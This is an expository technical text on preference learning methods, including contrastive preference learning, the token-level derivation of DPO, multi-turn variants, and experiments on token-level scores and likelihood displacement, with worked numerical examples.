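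Like DPO, CPL does not determine the probability of actions that nobody compared. This is dangerous for a robot, because an unfamiliar action can lead to states that the data doesn't cover.

Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the data compare only the first two of three actions, and each wins half the time. The original loss is the same for a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as for one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favors the first, which chooses only actions in the data. But the modified loss no longer corresponds to the likelihood of the preferences, so the theorem does not cover it.

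### Robot experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. For each task they trained a policy until it succeeded roughly half of the time, though the actual rates ranged from 16% to 60%. They recorded 2,500 episodes from each policy and cut them into segments of 64 steps. They labeled preferences between segments by regret, which they calculated using values from an oracle agent trained to 100% success. One dataset had 2,500 segments with every pair compared, and another had 20,000 segments with each used in one comparison.

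CPL first trained its policies to imitate the recorded behavior. Each policy produced a target movement plus random noise of fixed size, so log π(a|s) was effectively the negative squared distance between the target and the recorded movement. CPL therefore moved the policy's targets toward the movements in preferred segments and away from those in rejected ones.

The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model under the partial-return assumption and then optimizes it on the recorded data with implicit Q-learning. When policies received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers, CPL beat the other offline methods on five of the six tasks with few comparisons per segment, and it did better still when every pair was compared. When policies received camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one if every pair was compared, but the two were about equal on most tasks with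 few comparisons per segment. Training on images took 10.2 hours for CPL, with 2.1 million parameters, and 16.5 hours for P-IQL, with 9.6 million.

The labels came from the regret model itself, so these results show that CPL can learn from preferences that fit its assumption, but not whether people's preferences fit it. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should also help P-IQL, because an advantage works well as a reward. Even the oracle's labels were uncertain, because several ways of estimating the advantage that are equivalent in theory, including β log π, disagreed in practice. The researchers combined the rewards in a segment with the change in state value, because this estimate agreed best with the others.

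They also used real human preferences from an earlier project on simulated walking robots, with 100 preferences for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset. Because there were so few, the researchers first trained a model to predict people's choices between whole segments and used it to label many more pairs. The table compares CPL with P-IQL and Preference Transformer, which both learn a reward before optimizing a policy. Higher scores are better.

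| Dataset | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |

CPL clearly led on one dataset and was far behind on another, Walker medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker preferences did not follow the regret model, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result and did not test it.

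### Segments from imperfect policies

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that CPL treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. The optimal advantage assumes that perfect behavior follows each action. In recorded data, a clumsy policy may follow a good action with mistakes, and a learner that doesn't know which policy was acting may blame the bad result on chance. Cho and colleagues therefore replace Q with Q^π, the return when the policy π that produced the segment continues to act. The score of a step becomes

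Q^π(s,a) − V(s) = β log π*(a|s) − β D.

D is the KL divergence of π from π*, summed over the later states that π is expected to visit. This is the shortfall identity applied to the steps after the action. Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), requires a record of the policy that generated each segment. It estimates D from the next few steps of the same segment, and reduces to CPL if it uses none of them.

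The objection is partly misplaced. An action's optimal advantage does not depend on which policy took the action, and a later mistake lowers the score at the step where it happens. If people judge segments by adding up these advantages, CPL's theorem holds whatever policies produced the data. The real disagreement is about how people judge segments. PPL's score penalizes an action for mistakes that its policy is likely to make later, including some after the clip ends. It can also count one mistake several times, once for each earlier step. It is not obvious that raters judge this way.

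Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks, again with simulated regret labels. The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks, calculated from their results. The mixed data came from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) here means imitating the preferred segments.

| Data | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, all pairs compared | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
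| Similar policies, few comparisons | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed policies, all pairs compared | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed policies, few comparisons | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL had the highest average on every kind of data, although P-IQL was always better at opening doors. CPL came last, behind even simple imitation, which reverses the ranking in the original experiments. Cho and colleagues note that their labels may be noisier because they did not retrain the oracle on the recorded behavior. CPL's advantage over methods that learn a reward may therefore depend on accurate labels, which human raters rarely provide.

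### Training people to fit the model

If raters don't follow the preference model that an algorithm assumes, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how the raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how raters judged in the delivery game. They kept the rewards the same and changed only how people turned them into preferences.

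Showing people each segment's partial return or regret made their choices fit the corresponding model significantly better, in groups of about 40. Developers can't do this in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward they are trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate the numbers themselves also improved the fit for both models, in groups of 10.

The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and asked for their preferences in a new game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room for improvement, because untrained people's preferences already fitted the regret model better than trained people's preferences fitted the partial-return model.

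Changing the question had smaller effects. People's preferences moved significantly toward partial return when they were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. Another version of the game added tunnels with random exits, which separated good decisions from good outcomes. The researchers asked people playing this version which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to draw attention to outcomes, but the question moved their preferences significantly toward regret.

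Preferences that fit the assumed model more closely did not always yield a better reward. People trained to use partial return in the delivery game followed that model closely, but rewards learned from their preferences under the model produced worse policies than rewards learned the same way from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problem, which remains even when people follow the model perfectly. Most of the other interventions improved the learned rewards, but the groups were small and the games were simple. For language models, training raters this way would matter most in long conversations, because the two preference models usually agree when raters compare single responses.

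## The token-level derivation as inverse soft Q-learning, 2024

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and RLHF trains it token by token, but the original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as a single action. To remove this mismatch, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the DPO loss again in *From r to Q*, starting from the multi-step equations for Q and V. They obtained the same loss, but the new derivation also gives a meaning to the log-ratio of a single token.

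### Text generation as a decision process

The token-level decision process applies the multi-step problem to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and together they determine the next state. A response ends with an end-of-text token, after which there are no more rewards. Because the text only grows, generation never returns to an earlier state, and the possible responses to a prompt form a tree.

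In RLHF, the reward model gives one score to a complete response, as if the language model had made one decision. PPO then treats every token as a decision, and a separate network learns to predict the value of unfinished responses.

DPO's original derivation treats a complete response as a single decision. Nothing follows the response, so Q(x, y) equals r(x, y), and β times the log-ratio gives the reward up to a constant. For a token, Q also includes the value of the text that may follow, so Rafailov and colleagues had to relate a token's reward to Q before they could relate it to the policy. They assumed that people compare complete responses to the same prompt, and that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the sum of the token rewards in each response.

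### Running the Bellman equation backwards

The 2024 derivation takes the missing step from *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), a method for imitating experts. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses two nested loops. The outer loop searches for a reward under which the expert does better than other policies, and the inner loop finds the best policy for each candidate reward. Some methods instead train a reward network and a policy network against each other, which tends to be unstable. *IQ-Learn* avoids both the nested loops and the adversarial training by learning a single soft Q-function.

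With β = 1 and a weight of one on every action, a soft Q-function determines a value and a policy through the multi-step equations. It also determines a reward. The soft Bellman equation normally adds the immediate reward and the future value to get Q, and Garg and colleagues ran it backwards:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')].

The discount factor γ is below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The expectation is over next states. They proved that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa, so one can search over Q-functions instead of rewards.

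IQ-Learn's training objective is the expert's reward, calculated from Q with this formula, minus the soft value at the start, which is the most that any policy could collect including its entropy bonus. Another term keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The objective is concave over all possible Q-functions, so it has a single best answer, but that guarantee doesn't hold when Q is a neural network. On Atari games, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier imitation methods and needed a third of the interaction with the game. The rewards it recovered also correlated strongly with the true ones.

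In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) wrote the inversion for an arbitrary prior policy, intending it for robots. Meanwhile, CPL applied a similar idea to preferences between segments of behavior. The parts of the token-level derivation therefore existed before anyone applied them to DPO.

### The values cancel along a response

RLHF usually has no discount, and the next state is certain, so in the notation used so far the first equation is Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'). The third equation makes Q − V equal to β times the log-ratio. Together they give

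β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s).

So β times the log-ratio of a token is its reward plus the change in value that it brings about. Now add this up over a response that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

= Σ r(s,a) + [V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})]

= Σ r(s,a) − V(s₀).

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last value is zero because the text has ended. The total reward of a response is therefore β times the sum of its log-ratios, plus V(s₀), which depends only on the prompt.

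V(s₀) is the β log Z(x) term of the original derivation, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response. Maximizing the likelihood of the comparisons therefore gives the DPO loss, and the training code stays the same.

The value of the prompt cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) covers data with one scored response per prompt, where this value remains in the equation and has to be learned. The data need not come from any particular policy, because, as *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, the relation holds along every stretch of every response and involves only the tokens that occur. A Bellman equation, by contrast,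 relates the current value to the values after all possible next tokens.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response consists of two letters, each A or B. The reference chooses both with probability ½, β is 1, and the only reward is ln 4, or 1.386, for writing AA. It arrives with the second letter. Working backwards,

V(A) = log(½ × 4 + ½ × 1) = log 2.5 = 0.916,

V(B) = log(½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0,

V(start) = log(½ × 2.5 + ½ × 1) = log 1.75 = 0.560.

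The optimal policy starts with A with probability 0.714 and follows it with another A with probability 0.8. After B it has no preference.

| Response | Total reward | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.386 | 0.357 | 0.470 | 0.827 | 0.571 |
| AB | 0 | 0.357 | −0.916 | −0.560 | 0.143 |
| BA | 0 | −0.560 | 0 | −0.560 | 0.143 |
| BB | 0 | −0.560 | 0 | −0.560 | 0.143 |

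Adding V(start) = 0.560 to each sum gives the total reward, apart from rounding. The first A earns no reward itself, but it has a log-ratio of 0.357 because it makes AA possible. It has the same log-ratio in AB, where the second letter has a log-ratio of −0.916 because it rules out the reward. In BA and BB, the first letter has already ruled out the reward, so the second doesn't affect it.

How the total divides between the tokens depends on the reference. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a useful formula for the case where the only reward R comes at the end:

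V(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)],

with the average taken over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the text from s. A token's log-ratio is the log of the factor by which it raises this average. If the reference followed A with another A 90% of the time, the log-ratios for AA would be 0.454 and 0.078, because the first letter would nearly settle the matter. If it did so only 10% of the time, they would be 0.123 and 1.124. The reward is the same in all three cases. A high log-ratio on a word therefore marks a point where the prospects of the response improved by the reference model's standards, which may be some distance from the word that people liked.

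Zhang's theorem describes a policy that fits the rewards exactly. During training, or after imperfect training, the log-ratios need not match the advantages for the intended reward.

### Lemma 1 and the logits

Rafailov and colleagues' Lemma 1 states that, in the token-level decision process, reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one. Q determines the reward because r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') and V is computed from Q. For the other direction, if two different rewards led to the same Q, we could work back from the ends of the tree to a token where the rewards differ but agree on everything that could follow. The future value V(s') would be the same under both, so the two values of Q would differ at that token, which contradicts the assumption.

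The argument works because responses are finite and never revisit a state. Garg and colleagues needed a discount below 1 to cover processes with loops, but the tree makes a discount unnecessary. The appendix version of the lemma begins "for a fixed policy", following Garg and colleagues, but the proof compares optimal Q-functions, and β and the reference should be held fixed instead. Rafailov and colleagues extend the lemma to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Each action is the next, less noisy image, and a step counter in the state rules out loops.

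The title of their paper calls a language model "secretly a Q-function", and this depends on where they put the reference. They move the reference into the reward, as in the maximum entropy form described earlier, so their Q-function, written here as Q̃, is

Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s).

The optimal policy is then exp((Q̃ − V)/β), with no separate factor for the reference policy. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing. If it divides them by β first, as Rafailov and colleagues assume, its logits are values of Q̃ for some reward. Subtracting β log π_ref from each logit gives Q in the convention used here. In the example, Q at the start is 0.916 for A and 0 for B, while the logits are 0.223 and −0.693. The difference matters more with a realistic reference, because a token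 can have a high logit just because it is common in English.

Lemma 1 applies to every language model, including one with random weights, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding reward may be badly behaved. The information in a supervised model's logits depends on how the model was trained. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses the same correspondence to fine-tune models on example responses.

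Logits also have a free constant in each state. Adding 10 to both logits after the first A leaves every probability unchanged but raises V(A) by 10. As a result, the reward calculated for the first A falls from 0 to −10, and the rewards for both letters that can follow it rise by 10. Log-ratios don't have this problem, because normalizing the probabilities removes the constant.

### Many token rewards, one policy

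Moving the logits up and down in this way is an example of potential-based shaping, the change of reward that limited what Rust could learn from bus replacements. For any function Φ of the state, the shaped reward is

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When summed over a response, the added terms cancel like the values above, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The potential at the start depends only on the prompt. The potential at the end must be zero, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states as a condition for all tasks of finite length. Without this condition, setting Φ to −ln 4 at the end of AA would cancel the only reward in the example.

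The table compares the original token rewards with two shaped versions, the early reward and the log-ratio. The potential is 1 after the first A and 0 elsewhere for the early reward, and V for the log-ratio.

| | First A | First B | A after A | B after A | A or B after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Early reward | 1 | 0 | 0.386 | −1 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 0.357 | −0.560 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0 |

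In every row the total for AA exceeds the other totals by 1.386, so all three rewards predict the same preferences between complete responses and have the same soft-optimal policy. Comparisons of unfinished text could distinguish the three rewards. If people compared only the first letters and judged by the rewards received so far, they would prefer A to B 50% of the time under the original reward, 73% under the early reward and 71% under the log-ratio.

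Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For a given reference and any β above 0, each class of token rewards that differ only by shaping contains a reward of the form β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). This reward represents the same preferences as the rest of its class, provided that the two responses being compared start from the same prompt and run to the end, where V is zero. The proof uses V as the shaping potential. Like the 2023 theorem, Theorem 1 assumes that the reference gives every response some probability and that the policy can take any form.

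Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any reward on individual tokens. This is correct, but data on complete responses do not show which token people were rewarding. In a tree, any two token rewards that give every complete response the same total differ only by shaping. (The potential is the running sum of their differences from the start of the response.) The classes in Theorem 1 are therefore the same as the classes of whole-response rewards in the original theorem, with the totals spread over tokens in every possible way. Perfect data on complete responses would determine the totals up to a constant for each prompt, which is enough to determine the optimal policy and therefore the log-ratio of every token.

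One group of raters might object to a particular word, while another forms its judgment only at the final sentence. If both groups give each response the same total score, DPO will assign the same log-ratios to the same tokens for both. The log-ratios help in choosing what to write next because they indicate which tokens lead to better responses, but they are much weaker evidence of what the raters were reacting to.

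### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

The derivation assumed that people compare total rewards, but it could have started from regret. The values cancel here too, so the soft regret of a complete response is

Σ (V(s) − Q(s,a)) = V(s₀) − Σ r(s,a).

Both accounts therefore predict the same preferences between complete responses to one prompt, as they do with ordinary regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish another measure, the change in expected return, which adds the rewards in a segment to the value of its last state and subtracts the value of its first. This measure also agrees with regret when outcomes are certain, so the DPO loss is the same whichever measure raters use.

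This no longer holds when the next state depends partly on chance. For example, the state may include a user's reply or a tool's output, which the model doesn't choose.

### The leftover term

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what chance does to the derivation. They treat each turn of the model as an action, and the next state includes the message that comes back. With random messages, Q(s,a) is r(s,a) plus the average of V(s') over the possible replies. Repeating the sum gives

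Σ r(s,a) = V(s₀) + Σ β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + Σ (V(s') − E[V(s')]).

The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse the conversation stood after the actual replies than it would have on average. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, its size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of V across the turns. The sum is therefore small when replies are predictable or when they hardly affect what can still be achieved.

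In a variant of the two-letter example, the model chooses the first letter and a user chooses the second by tossing a coin. The value of the finished conversation is its final reward, so Q at the start is 0.693 for A and 0 for B, V(start) is 0.405, and the log-ratio of A is 0.288. The luck term is 0.693 for a conversation that ends in AA and −0.693 for one that ends in AB. People who judge by total reward prefer AA to AB 80% of the time. A loss built only from the model's log-ratios predicts 50% for any policy, because the model chose A in both conversations.

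Luck doesn't simply average out across comparisons, because the logistic function flattens for large reward differences. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another, a gamble, gives 8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal policy takes the gamble 73% of the time. People who compare one result of each action and judge by reward will prefer the gamble's result only about 45% of the time. They already choose the win almost always, so a larger win would hardly change how often they prefer the gamble. Unlimited such comparisons would train a policy that gambles about 45% of the time and so ranks the two actions wrongly.

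Xiong and colleagues describe the loss as biased when replies are random, which is true if raters judge by outcomes. The luck term is exactly the difference between judging by outcomes and judging by decisions. The sum of β log-ratios equals minus the soft regret even when the next state is random. Raters who judged the gamble by its prospects would prefer it 73% of the time, and the same loss would then recover the optimal policy. Whether multi-turn DPO needs a correction therefore depends on whether people judge outcomes or decisions, which cannot be determined from comparisons of single responses.

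Applying the soft-optimal formula to whole conversations does not solve the problem. In the coin example, it makes AA four times as likely as AB, although the coin makes them equally likely whenever the model starts with A. Zhang notes that such a target can change the odds of tool outputs the policy does not control, so there may be no policy that reaches it. The 2008 version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning overvalued gambles for the same reason.

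### Multi-turn versions of DPO

Xiong and colleagues chose a setting where the luck term is zero. Their models solve mathematics problems by writing code, and the code determines the interpreter's output. The summed log-ratios are therefore correct as long as they include only the tokens the model wrote. The interpreter's output stays in the context but is left out of the loss. Earlier attempts had applied ordinary DPO to the full transcript, as if the model had also written the interpreter's output.

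Each round of training collected new solutions from the current model and checked their final answers. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 model went from solving 77.5% of the problems to solving 83.9%. On MATH, a harder set, its score rose by 5.1 points to 51.2%. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH. The baselines are the models after supervised fine-tuning, so these gains also include the benefit of training on fresh data.

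For random replies, Xiong and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a network to estimate V, using it to calculate the luck in each conversation, and adding the result to the loss as a margin. This would bring back the value network that DPO had made unnecessary, and they note that direct preference learning then becomes hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) instead changes the penalty to compare how often the policy and the reference visit each state and take each action there, with later turns discounted. The solution has one partition function for all states, whereas the usual penalty gives one per state. This constant enters once per turn, so it cancels only between conversations of equal length, and the method normalizes for length to remove it. The environment's transition probabilities also cancel,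 leaving the DPO loss with a weight on each turn. With a discount of 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30.

This handles unequal lengths more convincingly than it handles chance. The solution treats the visiting frequencies as if they could take any values, but in the coin example no policy can visit AA more often than AB. Methods that build on it have the same difficulty. *SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social dialogue, makes the constant cancel by comparing segments of conversation instead of whole sessions. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trains assistants that ask users for missing details before calling a tool. It counts the users' answers and the tools' outputs as states, and compares conversations of different lengths.

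*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) keeps the value functions but doesn't assume a reward. It defines a Q-function directly from preferences between complete conversations, which splits the problem into a separate KL-regularized update at each state. The analysis also applies to single tokens.

Zhang's method learns from scored responses, so it can use a squared error instead of DPO's logistic function. Random tool outputs then add noise to the loss, but the amount doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is unaffected on average. However, the token-level version aims for only one improvement to the policy that generated the data, using that policy's ordinary Q-function, and its log-ratios are not the optimal soft advantages that Rafailov and colleagues described.

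## Testing the token-level reading, 2024 to 2026

For a soft-optimal policy, β times a token's log-ratio is its soft advantage, or how much the token improves the response's prospects. Only experiments can show whether DPO gives a real model log-ratios with this meaning. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries. They examined whether log-ratios are low on words that spoil a summary, whether searching for likely text produces better summaries, and why preferred responses become less likely during training.

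### Summaries with planted errors

In one Reddit post, a job applicant had asked for $38,000 to $45,000, received an offer of $38,000, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to $250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management position. They then computed each token's implicit reward, which was low on the wrong salary and job title and about the same as before on the other tokens. In two more examples, the implicit reward was low on "busted knee", in a summary of a post about shin splints, and on "iPhone", in a summary of a post about video cameras.

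The theory predicts this pattern, and the labels used in training applied only to whole summaries. But three examples judged by eye can't show how often the scores identify an error, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. There may also be a simpler explanation for the examples, that training made likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. Suppose the reference model's odds are 60 to 1 for the correct salary over the wrong one, and training squares all such odds. The wrong salary's log-ratio is then lower than the correct one's by log 60, or 4.1, even if no rater ever objected to a wrong number. Comparing the scores with the reference model's own log-probabilities would help to test this.

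Because of shaping, even accurate scores would not reveal which words raters disliked.

### How a label reaches single tokens

The DPO gradient gives every token in a rejected response the same weight, whether or not the token is wrong, so differences between tokens can emerge only over many pairs. If a word is equally common in preferred and rejected responses, updates raise its probability about as often as they lower it. For errors, updates mostly lower the probability.

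*Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) objects that this takes a lot of data. If a program has one wrong line, DPO also gives negative rewards to the correct lines that follow it. At the optimum this shouldn't happen, because a correct line that can no longer affect the outcome has a log-ratio of zero. The objection therefore applies to training on limited data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) accept that log-ratios are soft advantages at the optimum, but they still reduce the penalty on some image-related words in rejected descriptions, because a bad description can contain correct details.

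*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examined DPO's token scores for two answers to a question about putting five numbers in descending order. The scores were nearly uniform. They were lower on a few wrong tokens, such as "13", but did not reflect subtler differences between the answers. This is a single example, which the paper uses to support its own method. The same DPO model ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, so imprecise token scores can still add up to a useful score for the whole response.

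Their training results are more informative. They had GPT-4 rewrite each rejected answer, with the preferred answer as a guide, and used the result as the new preferred answer. The two answers in each pair then differed in fewer places, so fewer tokens could explain the preference. With the ordinary DPO loss, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 16.0% to 20.6%. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-4 writing better answers.

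### Scores that change during training

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 examples and measured token scores on 200 diagnostic samples at 15 checkpoints. They compared the fifth of tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, early and late in training. The two sets overlapped by 56%, compared with the 20% expected by chance, but a score from one checkpoint is still a poor guide to which tokens will matter later.

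Other researchers had found large scores on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute these scores to early training, because the ranking of tokens settles gradually. However, they measured settling by similarity to the final ranking, which rises toward 1 in almost any gradual process, and they did not check the late scores against labeled errors. They also found that scores fluctuated more where the reference model was uncertain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86), so a large score can be noise.

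They tested whether the scores are useful by weighting each token in the DPO loss according to the size of its score and the reference model's uncertainty. On Llama 3 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.8% with ordinary DPO, 41.2% with weights fixed early in training, and 50.6% with weights updated throughout. On MT-Bench, which includes mathematics and coding, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a similar run with different preference labels, the weakest categories were mathematics, reasoning and coding, where a single wrong token often matters most.

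Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, interpret the log-ratios in the opposite way, treating unusually high ones in rejected responses as signs of risk and adding a penalty that lowers them. If log-ratios were accurate soft advantages, the tokens with high log-ratios would be the best parts of the rejected responses, and penalizing them should do harm. Yet TLRS-DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.6% higher than DPO's in relative terms. Either many high log-ratios are inaccurate as soft advantages, or the penalty helps for another reason, such as keeping the policy closer to the reference.

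### Searching for likely text

Some systems improve a response by exploring several partial texts and keeping the most promising. They usually need a reward model and a separate network that estimates the value of unfinished text. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a soft-optimal policy makes both unnecessary. Suppose the search scores a partial text, running from state s₀ to state s_K, by

Σ [r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s)] + V(s_K).

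The token-level identity lets us replace each reward r(s,a) with β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − V(s'). The reference terms and the later values cancel, which leaves

V(s₀) + β Σ log π*(a|s).

The paper mistakenly puts a minus sign before V(s₀), but this doesn't affect the ranking because the term is the same for every candidate. In the two-letter example, starting with A scores log ½ + 0.916 = 0.223 by the first formula and 0.560 + log 0.714 = 0.223 by the second.

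The search therefore favors text that is likely under the reference as well as text with a high reward. In the three-response example at β = 2, it would return the response with the lowest reward, which has a probability of 0.538.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea with beam search, which extends the k most likely partial texts at each step. They generated summaries for 256 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared these with the dataset's preferred summaries. For models trained at three values of β, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over one beam. The standard error of a win rate on 256 prompts is about 3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. But beam search can also improve text from models without preference training, so running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the gain depends on DPO.

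With more than five beams, summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The researchers interpreted this as over-optimization, in which a wider search finds text whose learned reward is too high. The growth in length is surprising because adding a token can never raise the probability of a text. Longer summaries can score higher in the search only if the model assigns a low probability to stopping earlier, or if the search adjusts for length.

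The same identity applies to proxy tuning, which steers a large model without training it. At each token, it multiplies the large model's probabilities by a power of the ratio between a small tuned model's probabilities and those of its untuned version. This ratio is the exponential of a soft advantage divided by β. However, the advantage reflects how the small model would continue the text, and the large model might continue it differently.

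### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. Its loss allows this because the loss depends only on the gap between their implicit rewards. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that lowering the rejected response's probability can widen this gap more easily than raising the preferred one's. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.002 to 0.001 widens the gap as much as doubling the preferred response's probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

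Rafailov and colleagues argue that the fall is to be expected. For any policy π, with responses drawn from the reference,

E[β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the definition of KL divergence with the sign reversed, so any change in the policy makes the average negative. In the three-response example at β = 1, the average is −0.284, even though two of the three responses became more likely.

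To apply this to preferred responses, suppose the developers fine-tuned the reference model on them, as is common. If the reference reproduces their distribution exactly, averaging over preferred responses is the same as averaging over the reference, so their average log-ratio must fall below zero. The summarization runs fit this prediction. After fine-tuning on preferred summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the rewards showed little overall trend, and those of preferred summaries stayed above zero. In a robot task trained with contrastive preference learning, implicit rewards rose when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning.

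The identity holds for any method that changes the policy, including RLHF, but it doesn't determine how the probability of an individual response changes. A preferred response can lose probability because a better one gains it. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the probability of the second response falls from 0.200 to 0.193, although people prefer it to the first. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds another harmless cause. A DPO step raises a response's likelihood if its true chance of winning is higher than the policy currently predicts, so the likelihood of a response that usually wins can still fall if the policy overestimates its chance of winning.

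The identity also doesn't determine the course of training. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, the implicit reward of preferred responses under DPO rose and then declined to about +2. This is still above zero, so these responses could not have been distributed like samples from the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual preferred responses and found that, of those that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely through the next three. A modified loss, which strengthens the regularization on a response as its likelihood falls, cut this share to 4.21%. The identity holds under both losses, so it can't explain the difference.

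### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while training reduces the loss, and they look for its cause in the network's internal representations. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the risk is greater in mathematics, where few responses are correct.

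In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

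These figures are the largest drops between any two training steps, and some were temporary. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained the most after 5 steps, but variants of "no" had overtaken it by step 25. After 100 steps, the preferred word or its variants had made the main gains in all six settings that the researchers list in detail.

A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of that token's vector and the hidden state, a vector the network produces from the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also changes the logits of all other tokens.

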